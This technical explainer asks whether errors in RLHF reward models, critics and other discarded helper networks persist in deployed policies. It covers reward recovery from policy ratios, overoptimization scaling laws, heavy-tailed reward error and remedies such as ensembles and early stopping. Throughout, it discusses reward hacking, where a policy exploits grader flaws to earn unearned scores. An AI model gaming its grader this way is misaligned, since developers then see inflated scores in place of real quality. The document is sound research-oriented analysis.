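# Do reward models, critics and other networks discarded after training leave marks on the deployed model?

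## Which networks are thrown away after training, and how can they still matter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and several other neural networks help to train it. A reward model scores the policy's answers, a critic predicts each score in advance, and developers compare the policy with a frozen copy of an earlier version to measure how far it has changed. Developers of game-playing agents use similar helper networks. In both cases, developers usually set the helpers aside after training and deploy only the policy.

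Helper networks make errors. A reward model may score long answers too highly, or a critic may misjudge where a solution went wrong. These errors may persist in the policy after the helper network is discarded, but researchers have studied this less than one might expect. Puri and Prakash (2026) note in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that reward models get much less attention than the policies they score, even though developers use them to train other models. Interconnects made a similar complaint in its early 2024 essay *Why reward models are key for alignment*, saying that developers treat reward models as by-products of training and almost ignore what they could learn from them.

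### One training run, from start to release

A training run starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations until it answers questions instead of continuing them. They then make copies of it. One copy becomes the policy, which continues to train, and another becomes the reference policy, whose weights stay frozen. The reference policy is used only to compute the probability it assigns to each token the policy writes.

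Another copy usually becomes the reward model. Developers replace its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities over the vocabulary, with a scalar head, a linear layer that outputs a single number. In Puri and Prakash's formulation, the score is the dot product of the head's weights and the network's last-layer activation at the last token, so even a thousand-word answer is scored from the activation vector at one position.

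The reward model learns from comparisons. In the usual arrangement, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

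Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other and about 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower, so the pairs that the network ranks wrongly influence training the most. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it.

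The loss also contains no information about why a person chose an answer. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, a network can lower its loss by rewarding length. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calls this reward misgeneralization, in which the reward model overfits to features that correlate with human preference but don't capture it. As a precaution, most developers train a reward model for only a single pass over the data, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*.

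Next, in reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most early RLHF used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also requires a critic.

Developers use a critic because the score arrives only at the end of an answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, and reward models judge unfinished text poorly. When Interconnects fed a public reward model a sentence bit by bit, "I love to walk" scored −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305, but adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.201. At every token, a critic estimates the reward that the current policy can expect to earn from that point on. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), developers start from the fine-tuned model, or from the reward model if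 they have one, add a scalar head, and train the critic to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that the policy's answers actually earn. The critic's training doesn't use human labels directly.

PPO compares what happened with what the critic predicted. The result is the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token was than the policy's average choice at that point. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO also limits the step. Writing ρ for the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A for the advantage, PPO maximises

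$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Once a favoured token has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, the expression becomes constant, and that batch stops raising the token's probability. A separate penalty on distance from the reference policy applies throughout the run. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

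*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that developers keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains, so that the target stays the same, whereas the critic has to keep updating as the policy changes. An error in the reward model therefore persists throughout training and can push the policy in the same direction thousands of times, while an error in the critic may be gone a hundred steps later. Reward model errors probably leave a larger mark on the policy for this reason, but someone would need to measure the effect to confirm it.

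Some training runs add auxiliary heads, which are extra output layers on top of the trunk (the layers that all the heads share). A common case in language models is multi-token prediction, where additional layers learn from the same text to predict tokens further ahead. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes fine-tuning with two such layers and adding their loss to the main one. Developers do not always treat these layers as temporary. *GLM-5* (2026), on a large Chinese model, reports using multi-token prediction to generate answers faster during reinforcement learning, and that speedup is also a reason to keep the layers after training.

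At release, the developer serves or publishes the policy. The reference policy, the reward model and the critic aren't needed to answer users, so the developer stores or deletes them, along with any heads that have no further use. Some reward models are themselves public. Puri and Prakash worked with two of these and note that practitioners download such models and use them as is.

### What laboratories still use in 2026

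The critic has lost the most ground. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this kind of training, gives the reasons: a critic is usually about as large as the policy, it roughly doubles the memory a run needs, and when its predictions drift the advantages drift with them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the critic's prediction:

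$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. GLM-5's training on agent tasks subtracts the group average but omits the division.

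Some researchers still use critics, however, because GRPO needs several attempts at each task and each attempt can take a lot of compute. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to operate a Linux terminal, on tasks that could run past 300 rounds of commands. With only one attempt per task, they had no group to average, so they used PPO and trained a critic alongside the policy, at 30 times the policy's learning rate. The share of tasks the model solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of terminal work, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

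Programs have partly replaced reward models. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the final answer or run the tests, and the result is used as the reward. DeepSeek's researchers said they trained their R1-Zero model with only rule-based rewards because a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). In reward hacking, the policy earns a high score by exploiting the grader's flaws.

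Much of what people want from a language model has no such check, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge, often with a rublic, a written list of criteria. *PaperGym* (2026) describes training a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the base model reading each plan alongside a reference answer and giving a yes or no on every criterion. This method needs no separately trained reward model. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA researchers did train the judge, using GRPO to turn a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model into one that reasons about two answers before scoring them. They cite work in which such generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and lower the risk of reward hacking. However, the RLHF Book reports that language-model judges tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

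*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together, so the grader is part of the deployed model. DeepSeek still trained more than ten specialist models that users never interact with, mostly through reinforcement learning in individual domains. It then trained the released model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the released model had written.

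The Bradley-Terry reward model is one grader among several, but it is still in use. GLM-5's developers combine rules with trained reward models and generative ones, and Puri and Prakash describe Bradley-Terry models as what supervises production RLHF. Replacing a network with a program doesn't remove the problem of undeserved reward, because a weak test suite can give unearned reward just as a bad reward model can. When Yang and colleagues had a language model audit 15,000 candidate tasks, it accepted 5,902 at the first full pass and rejected 5,847, with the rest borderline. Reasons for rejection included verifiers too weak to confirm that the agent had reached the goal, and requirements that the instructions never mentioned.

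### What counts as a lasting mark

An error in a helper network leaves a lasting mark if, once that network is gone, the deployed policy still differs from the one the same run would have produced without the error. Developers can seldom afford to repeat a full-scale run without the error, so much of the evidence has to come from small models or indirect signs. An error that slows training but leads to the same final model leaves no mark. Correct lessons from a reward model persist by the same mechanism, but they do not count as marks because they are what training is meant to produce.

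The definition is hard to apply when a reward model's flaw comes from its data. If the people who compared the answers favored long ones, a reward model that rewards length has fitted its data accurately and reproduced their error. Rafailov and colleagues' method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and a policy trained that way could also learn to favor length. Finding the same flaw in a reward model and its policy is therefore not enough to show that the policy got it from the reward model, because both may have got it from the data.

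An error can get into the policy by four routes:

- The reward itself is wrong, and training makes the wrong outputs more likely.
- The advantage estimate is wrong even though the reward is right, because the critic misjudged what to expect, and the update has the wrong size or direction.
- The policy shares layers with a critic or an auxiliary head, whose training alters weights that the policy keeps.
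- Outputs of a policy that a flawed grader shaped or selected become training data for a later model.

Developers now routinely train models on other models' outputs, a practice that is easy to overlook. According to the RLHF Book, DeepSeek's researchers took a version of R1 from near the end of its reinforcement learning, filtered its answers, and built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. The outputs can also come from other companies' models. NVIDIA's fine-tuning set for Nemotron 3.5 Super included mathematics and science solutions by Kimi K3, proofs by DeepSeek V4 Pro and competition programs by GLM-5.2. If a grader at one of those laboratories had wrongly rewarded some habit, the habit could appear in NVIDIA's model even though NVIDIA never had the grader. These examples don't show that this has happened, but an audit limited to a laboratory's own graders would miss habits acquired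 this way.

### Why the reward outlives the reward model

For the reward route there is an exact result. Take a single prompt x. RLHF with a penalty looks for the policy π that maximises expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The sum of the logarithm terms, weighted by π, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets the price of movement. Now consider this candidate:

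$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

It multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

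Substitute this for r in the objective. The reference terms cancel, and what remains is the form that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best achievable policy is π\*.

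Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can use the reward equation to recover the reward, apart from an amount that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. They take the log of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for an answer and multiply it by β. The missing amount cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss never fixed it. Rafailov and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", prove that two reward functions that differ only by such an amount imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

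If training reached the optimum, deleting the reward model afterwards therefore leaves every gap between two of its scores in the released model's probabilities, including the gaps that were mistakes. This result concerns only output probabilities, so the policy need not contain anything like a copy of the reward model, or any internal notion of reward. The result also suggests that when DeepSeek trains one model to match the probabilities of more than ten specialists, the student has to match whatever the specialists' graders got wrong.

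A worked example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose the reference policy opens 2% of its answers by complimenting the user on the question. The reward model scores answers with the compliment 0.5 higher than they deserve, and otherwise the two kinds of answer score the same. At the optimum the share of answers with the compliment is

$$p = \frac{0.02\, e^{0.5/\beta}}{0.02\, e^{0.5/\beta} + 0.98}.$$

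With β = 0.1 the exponential factor is about 148. The odds of a compliment go from 1 in 49 against to about 3 to 1 on, and the habit appears in about 75% of answers. With β = 0.5 the factor is only 2.7 and the share ends at about 5%. Running the β = 0.1 case backwards recovers the error:

$$0.1 \times \left[\log\frac{0.75}{0.02} - \log\frac{0.25}{0.98}\right] \approx 0.5$$

The bonus is small. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 0.5 gives an answer a 62% chance of beating an otherwise equal one, a slight preference that someone evaluating the reward model could easily miss. Optimisation turns this preference into the policy's normal behaviour. The size of the bonus means little without β because, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out, multiplying the reward and β by the same factor doesn't change the optimal policy. A bonus of 5 with β = 1 would also give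 75%.

### Where the result stops applying

Real training does not reach the optimum. It runs for a limited number of clipped steps, and all prompts share the same weights, so raising one probability changes others. The log ratio of an actual policy still defines a reward for which that policy *would* be optimal, but this can differ from the reward the developers used. If the run in the example had stopped when compliments reached 20% of answers, the same calculation would give a bonus of 0.25, half the true value. Incomplete training leaves a smaller mark in this example, and it also makes the reward model's errors harder to infer from the policy.

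Even a large error in the reward model can vanish when the network is discarded, if the error concerns an output the policy rarely produces. Suppose the reference policy produces a phrase once in a million answers and the reward model overrates it by 2 points. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the phrase's odds by about 485 million, and at the optimum nearly every answer would contain it. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the policy produces, and at the starting rate the phrase has about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 100,000 answers. If it never appears, the reward model never scores it, and the policy's log ratio for that phrase reflects only spillover from training on other text.

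A policy and a reward model can also behave differently after learning from the same data. Puri and Prakash took 1,000 pairs of medical answers, labelled the harmful answer in each pair as the better one, and trained both kinds of model on them. Across eight areas of advice, the share of test pairs in which the model favoured the harmful answer rose from 0% to 87.6% for a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 24.8% to 66.8% for the corresponding language model, trained with DPO. With Qwen3-8B the gap was wider, at 91.5% for the reward model and 30.0% for the language model. This doesn't strictly test the formula, because the researchers measured the language models by the likelihood of each answer and not by its ratio to the reference, but it is a reason not to treat the two kinds of model as interchangeable. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers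 a reason to expect differences: a reward computed from token probabilities depends more on an answer's exact wording than a reward from a scalar head does, and it generalises less well when the wording changes.

When a model only writes text, each token leads to exactly one next state, the text so far plus that token. An agent that uses tools also gets replies from outside, and the same command may bring different results. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives that, when transitions are random in this way, the terms for the expected value of the next state no longer cancel along the sequence, and the exact reward cannot be recovered from the policy's probabilities alone.

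The recovery also requires the reference policy, as Interconnects pointed out about DPO. An outsider who has only the released model can see compliments in 75% of its answers, but cannot tell whether training raised that figure from 2% or it was already 75% before training. The frozen reference policy may therefore be as useful for the recovery as the reward model.

Finally, the RLHF Book notes that the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model has become less common with the turn to programmatic rewards, and that many training setups for reasoning models switch it off entirely. With β at zero, the reward can no longer be recovered from the ratio. The grader's errors can still do harm. In the example, a smaller β meant a larger share of compliments, and as β approaches zero that share approaches 100%. Without the penalty, the size of each training step and the decision to stop are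 mostly what keep a policy from following a grader's error all the way.

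## What happens when a policy is trained too hard against a reward model?

When developers start training a policy against a reward model, the policy's answers usually improve, according to both the reward model's scores and people's judgement. With more training, the scores keep rising, but real quality levels off and often falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. It can turn a small error in the reward model into a large change in the policy, and how large depends heavily on when the developers stop training.

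### Measuring the damage with a stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

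They optimised against the proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, they drew n answers to each prompt from the policy and kept the one the proxy scored highest. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but it shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which for n = 1,000 is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). For reinforcement learning they used PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

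Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score, they fitted one law to each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast the policy improves at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial rather than deriving them, but the best-of-n law, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

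Setting each derivative to zero gives the point where the gold score peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

In a reinforcement learning run with the invented constants α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, the gain peaks at 1.55, when d = e^2.33 ≈ 10.3 and the KL divergence is about 106. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, with a gain of 1.29 at a KL of 25 and 1.43 at twice the peak KL. The gain falls to 1.01 at a KL of 400 and to zero at about 786, where the gold model rates the policy no higher than the one the developer started with. Under this law, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak KL, whatever the constants.

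Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across proxy sizes while β shrank as the proxies grew, and the peak is very sensitive to β. If β in the example falls from 0.15 to 0.13, the peak moves from a KL of 106 to about 297, and the best gain rises from 1.55 to 2.24. More data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Training on the same data four times did not improve the gold score, whereas four times as much fresh data improved it substantially.

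Using a larger policy and adding a KL penalty both had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It kept the policy at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

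Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, because simple random noise in the proxy score would not cause it. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, half of every gain in the proxy score would be a real gain in the gold score, which would never fall. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

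The experiment doesn't account for people marking the wrong answer as better, because the gold model is right by definition.

### How much divergence a set of comparisons can support

For the amount of preference data, Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. There are many possible answers, and their true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which someone has picked without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come. Developers may then use the comparisons however they like, as long as the policy stays within a KL divergence of K from a starting policy that takes no account of reward. The gain in true reward then satisfies

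$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

This formula combines two limits. A policy with a divergence of K can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they carry no information about other answers. So at best the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when K and the amount of relevant data are large. Label noise changes the formula's constant for smaller budgets but not its form.

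The practical advice is to let K grow like log(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and an invented p of 0.01, log(pM) is about 8 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing K by only 2.3 nats, which would raise the ceiling on the gain by about 12%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score reached by best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M did about as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, the square root of log M had a statistically significant lead over log M. The results are strong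 evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

However, they reselected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that this takes far less divergence than reinforcement learning for a similar improvement. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) report a reinforcement learning run on summarising Reddit posts in which the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100. They varied the number of comparisons between 116,000 and 2.3 million, and log M is below 15 across that range. A developer who used log(pM) as the KL limit for such a run would stop much too soon. Only the limit's slow growth with data is likely to carry over to reinforcement learning.

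The formula is also an upper bound that levels off and never falls. In the construction that nearly reaches it, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons. Following such an estimate too far does no harm on average, but real reward models are worse estimates than this.

### Why a low average error does not protect the policy

Developers check a reward model on held-out comparisons, which measure its average accuracy on the kind of text in the data. Optimisation then moves the policy to other text. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a summary of work with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others for the ICML conference in 2025, Lukas calls the outcome an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has a low error but the policy that is optimal for it has a high regret. Regret is how far the policy's true return falls short of the best possible, on a normalised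 scale.

Formally, given a tolerated error ε and a tolerated regret L, a data distribution is safe if optimising a policy for *any* reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a regret below L. If the distribution gives every possible case some probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. But the required ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest case, and a language model's rarest answers have probabilities so close to zero that no feasible amount of training would achieve an error that low.

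But in practice developers have a fixed ε, and if some bad policy's outputs are rare enough in the data, then some reward model passes the error test and still makes that policy optimal. Such a reward model scores common outputs accurately but greatly overrates those rare ones. The post gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in countless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and a reward model could overrate that style with almost no loss of measured accuracy.

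The theorem also applies to RLHF with a KL penalty if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces a phrase once in a million answers. If the reward model overrates that phrase by 2 points and is right about everything else, its average error is only two millionths of a point, but with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, nearly every answer at the optimum contains the phrase.

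The post stresses that this is a worst-case analysis. It proves that such a reward model exists, but not how likely training is to produce one. The policy also has to produce the rare answer, or something that leads towards it, before training can strengthen it. But Ono and colleagues measured a milder form of the problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. As training moved their policy away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers, measured against the gold model's judgements, fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing.

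### When a KL penalty can fail altogether

A KL penalty is supposed to prevent overoptimization by keeping the policy close to text on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if very large errors in the reward model are common enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

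Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Their construction is short. Choose a high threshold t, and shift the policy so that it produces outputs with errors above t a fraction c/t of the time. Each of these outputs adds more than t to the proxy reward, so the average rises by about c or more. The price in KL divergence is roughly

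$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}.$$

Let c = 5, and suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, a heavy tail. At t = 1,000, 0.5% of the policy's outputs have errors above t, and the divergence is about 0.07 nats. At t = 1,000,000, only five outputs in a million have to be above t for the same gain of 5 or more, and the divergence drops to about 0.00015 nats. If the chance of an error above t is e^−t instead, the divergence at t = 1,000 is close to 5 nats, and raising t further does not reduce it.

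When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely diverging from the starting model. If the true reward is light-tailed, some of these policies have a true reward no better than the starting model's. No KL penalty rules them out, however strict it is. The opposite result needs more assumptions. If the error and true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without bound.

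The assumption that the proxy's error is independent of true quality is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is unbiased, with errors that average zero at every level of quality, but is noisy for mediocre answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The answers with the highest proxy scores are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, and selecting harder for the proxy brings the true reward back to its average.

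Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the Starling 7B reward model looked roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the ones they found were very improbable. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophic case therefore probably does not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues saw, and Kwa and colleagues suspect a dependence between error and quality instead. They add that their search may have missed heavier tails, and that OpenAI's reward models could differ from open ones.

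Training also won't necessarily find such policies, and a bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 returned by a program, rules them out. With that reward and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalty can multiply the odds of one answer against another by at most e^10, about 22,000, which is still enough for a wrongly awarded 1 to do harm.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

If the trouble comes from errors in a separate reward model, developers could try training without one. DPO does this, as do two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used each of the three methods to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven settings of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with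 human ones.

Under all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The decline often began early, and runs with a loose limit on divergence tended to do best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The law that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fit them about as well. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, so the choice of loss and the size of the model both matter. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

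The cause differs somewhat from the one in RLHF, because DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new outputs. Its loss depends only on the answers in the data and leaves the probabilities of all other answers largely unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and two comparisons that rank the first two in opposite orders. The loss is at its minimum when the policy gives each of those two answers a probability of one half, but also when it gives them both zero and always produces the third, which appears in neither comparison. In a small artificial environment with a single comparison, all three methods did move probability to sequences outside the data.

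So some effects that might be blamed on a discarded reward model would have happened without one. A limited set of comparisons doesn't cover every case, and training has to fill the gaps, either in a separate network or in the policy's own weights.

### How well the remedies work

Developers would ideally stop training when the true reward peaks, but they cannot see it. They can instead run other tests during training and stop when the results get worse. *EvalStop* (2026) describes an automatic version for companies that run many customers' training jobs. It was tested only in a simulation, without real training runs. Of the runs it flagged, 98% were overoptimizing, and it flagged only 1.5% of the healthy ones. In the same simulation, two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point or when the loss levels off, either flagged far too many healthy runs or missed many more bad ones. A detector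 of this kind can only catch declines that its tests measure.

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They tried taking the lowest of the five scores, and also taking the average and subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

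$$R(x,y) = \text{mean}_i\, r_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\text{var}_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Both rules stopped overoptimization in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. With PPO, they reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Stopping it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality.

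Disagreement among reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but that even these left some reward hacking in place because all the members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its policy approaches the one that is optimal for the members' average reward. Averaging cancels independent errors but leaves any bias the members share.

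Ono and colleagues compared several remedies on equal terms, with a gold model as judge. Their own method addresses errors in the sign of the advantage, because training makes a bad answer more likely if the reward model wrongly places it above the group's average. For each answer, they compute how much the reward model's final-layer weights would have to change to flip the sign, and they reduce the influence of answers for which a small change is enough. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won against a human-written or other reference answer.

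| Task and policy | Before RL | Plain RL | Ensemble of three | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
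| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, plain reinforcement learning made both policies worse. On summaries it improved all four, in one case from 36% to 90%, so training against a flawed reward model can still improve a policy a great deal. The ensemble did better than plain training on AlpacaFarm but worse on every summarising run. These results look much worse than those of Coste and colleagues, and one reason may be that Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal. That can't be the whole reason, since using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help the Pythia 1B policy on summaries. Some of the ensemble's figures also come from a single run.

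Their method came first in five of the six settings. In the sixth, summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a rival method that discourages outputs unlike the reward model's training data had the top win rate, 78.3%. Their method still needed a KL penalty, and its gold score also collapsed when the penalty was very small. The summarising run that peaked at a KL of about 100 had a lower gold score at its peak than their method had at the end. But the researchers used the gold model to tune every method, including their own. A laboratory has no gold model, so it would probably get worse results with all of them.

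Miao and colleagues change the reward model itself by adding an information bottleneck. They train it to compress each answer into a small internal representation, with a penalty for keeping anything that doesn't help predict the preference. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were outliers among these representations, so Miao and colleagues also penalise the policy for answers whose representations lie far from those of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. The share of outliers can also signal when to stop training early.

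With GPT-4 as judge, the new reward model alone produced clearly better policies than a standard one. For Qwen2.5-7B on requests for help, it won 71% of comparisons and lost 13%. Its lead was smaller against an ensemble that averages its members' scores, with 35% won and 22% lost. Adding a KL penalty to the standard reward model made it hard to beat on harmlessness but limited how helpful the policy became. Against that combination, the new model won 62% and lost 15% on helpfulness, but won 30% and lost 38% on harmlessness. It also lost narrowly on harmlessness with Llama3-8B. When the penalty on outliers was added to the new model, it led the Qwen harmlessness comparison by 34% to 27%.

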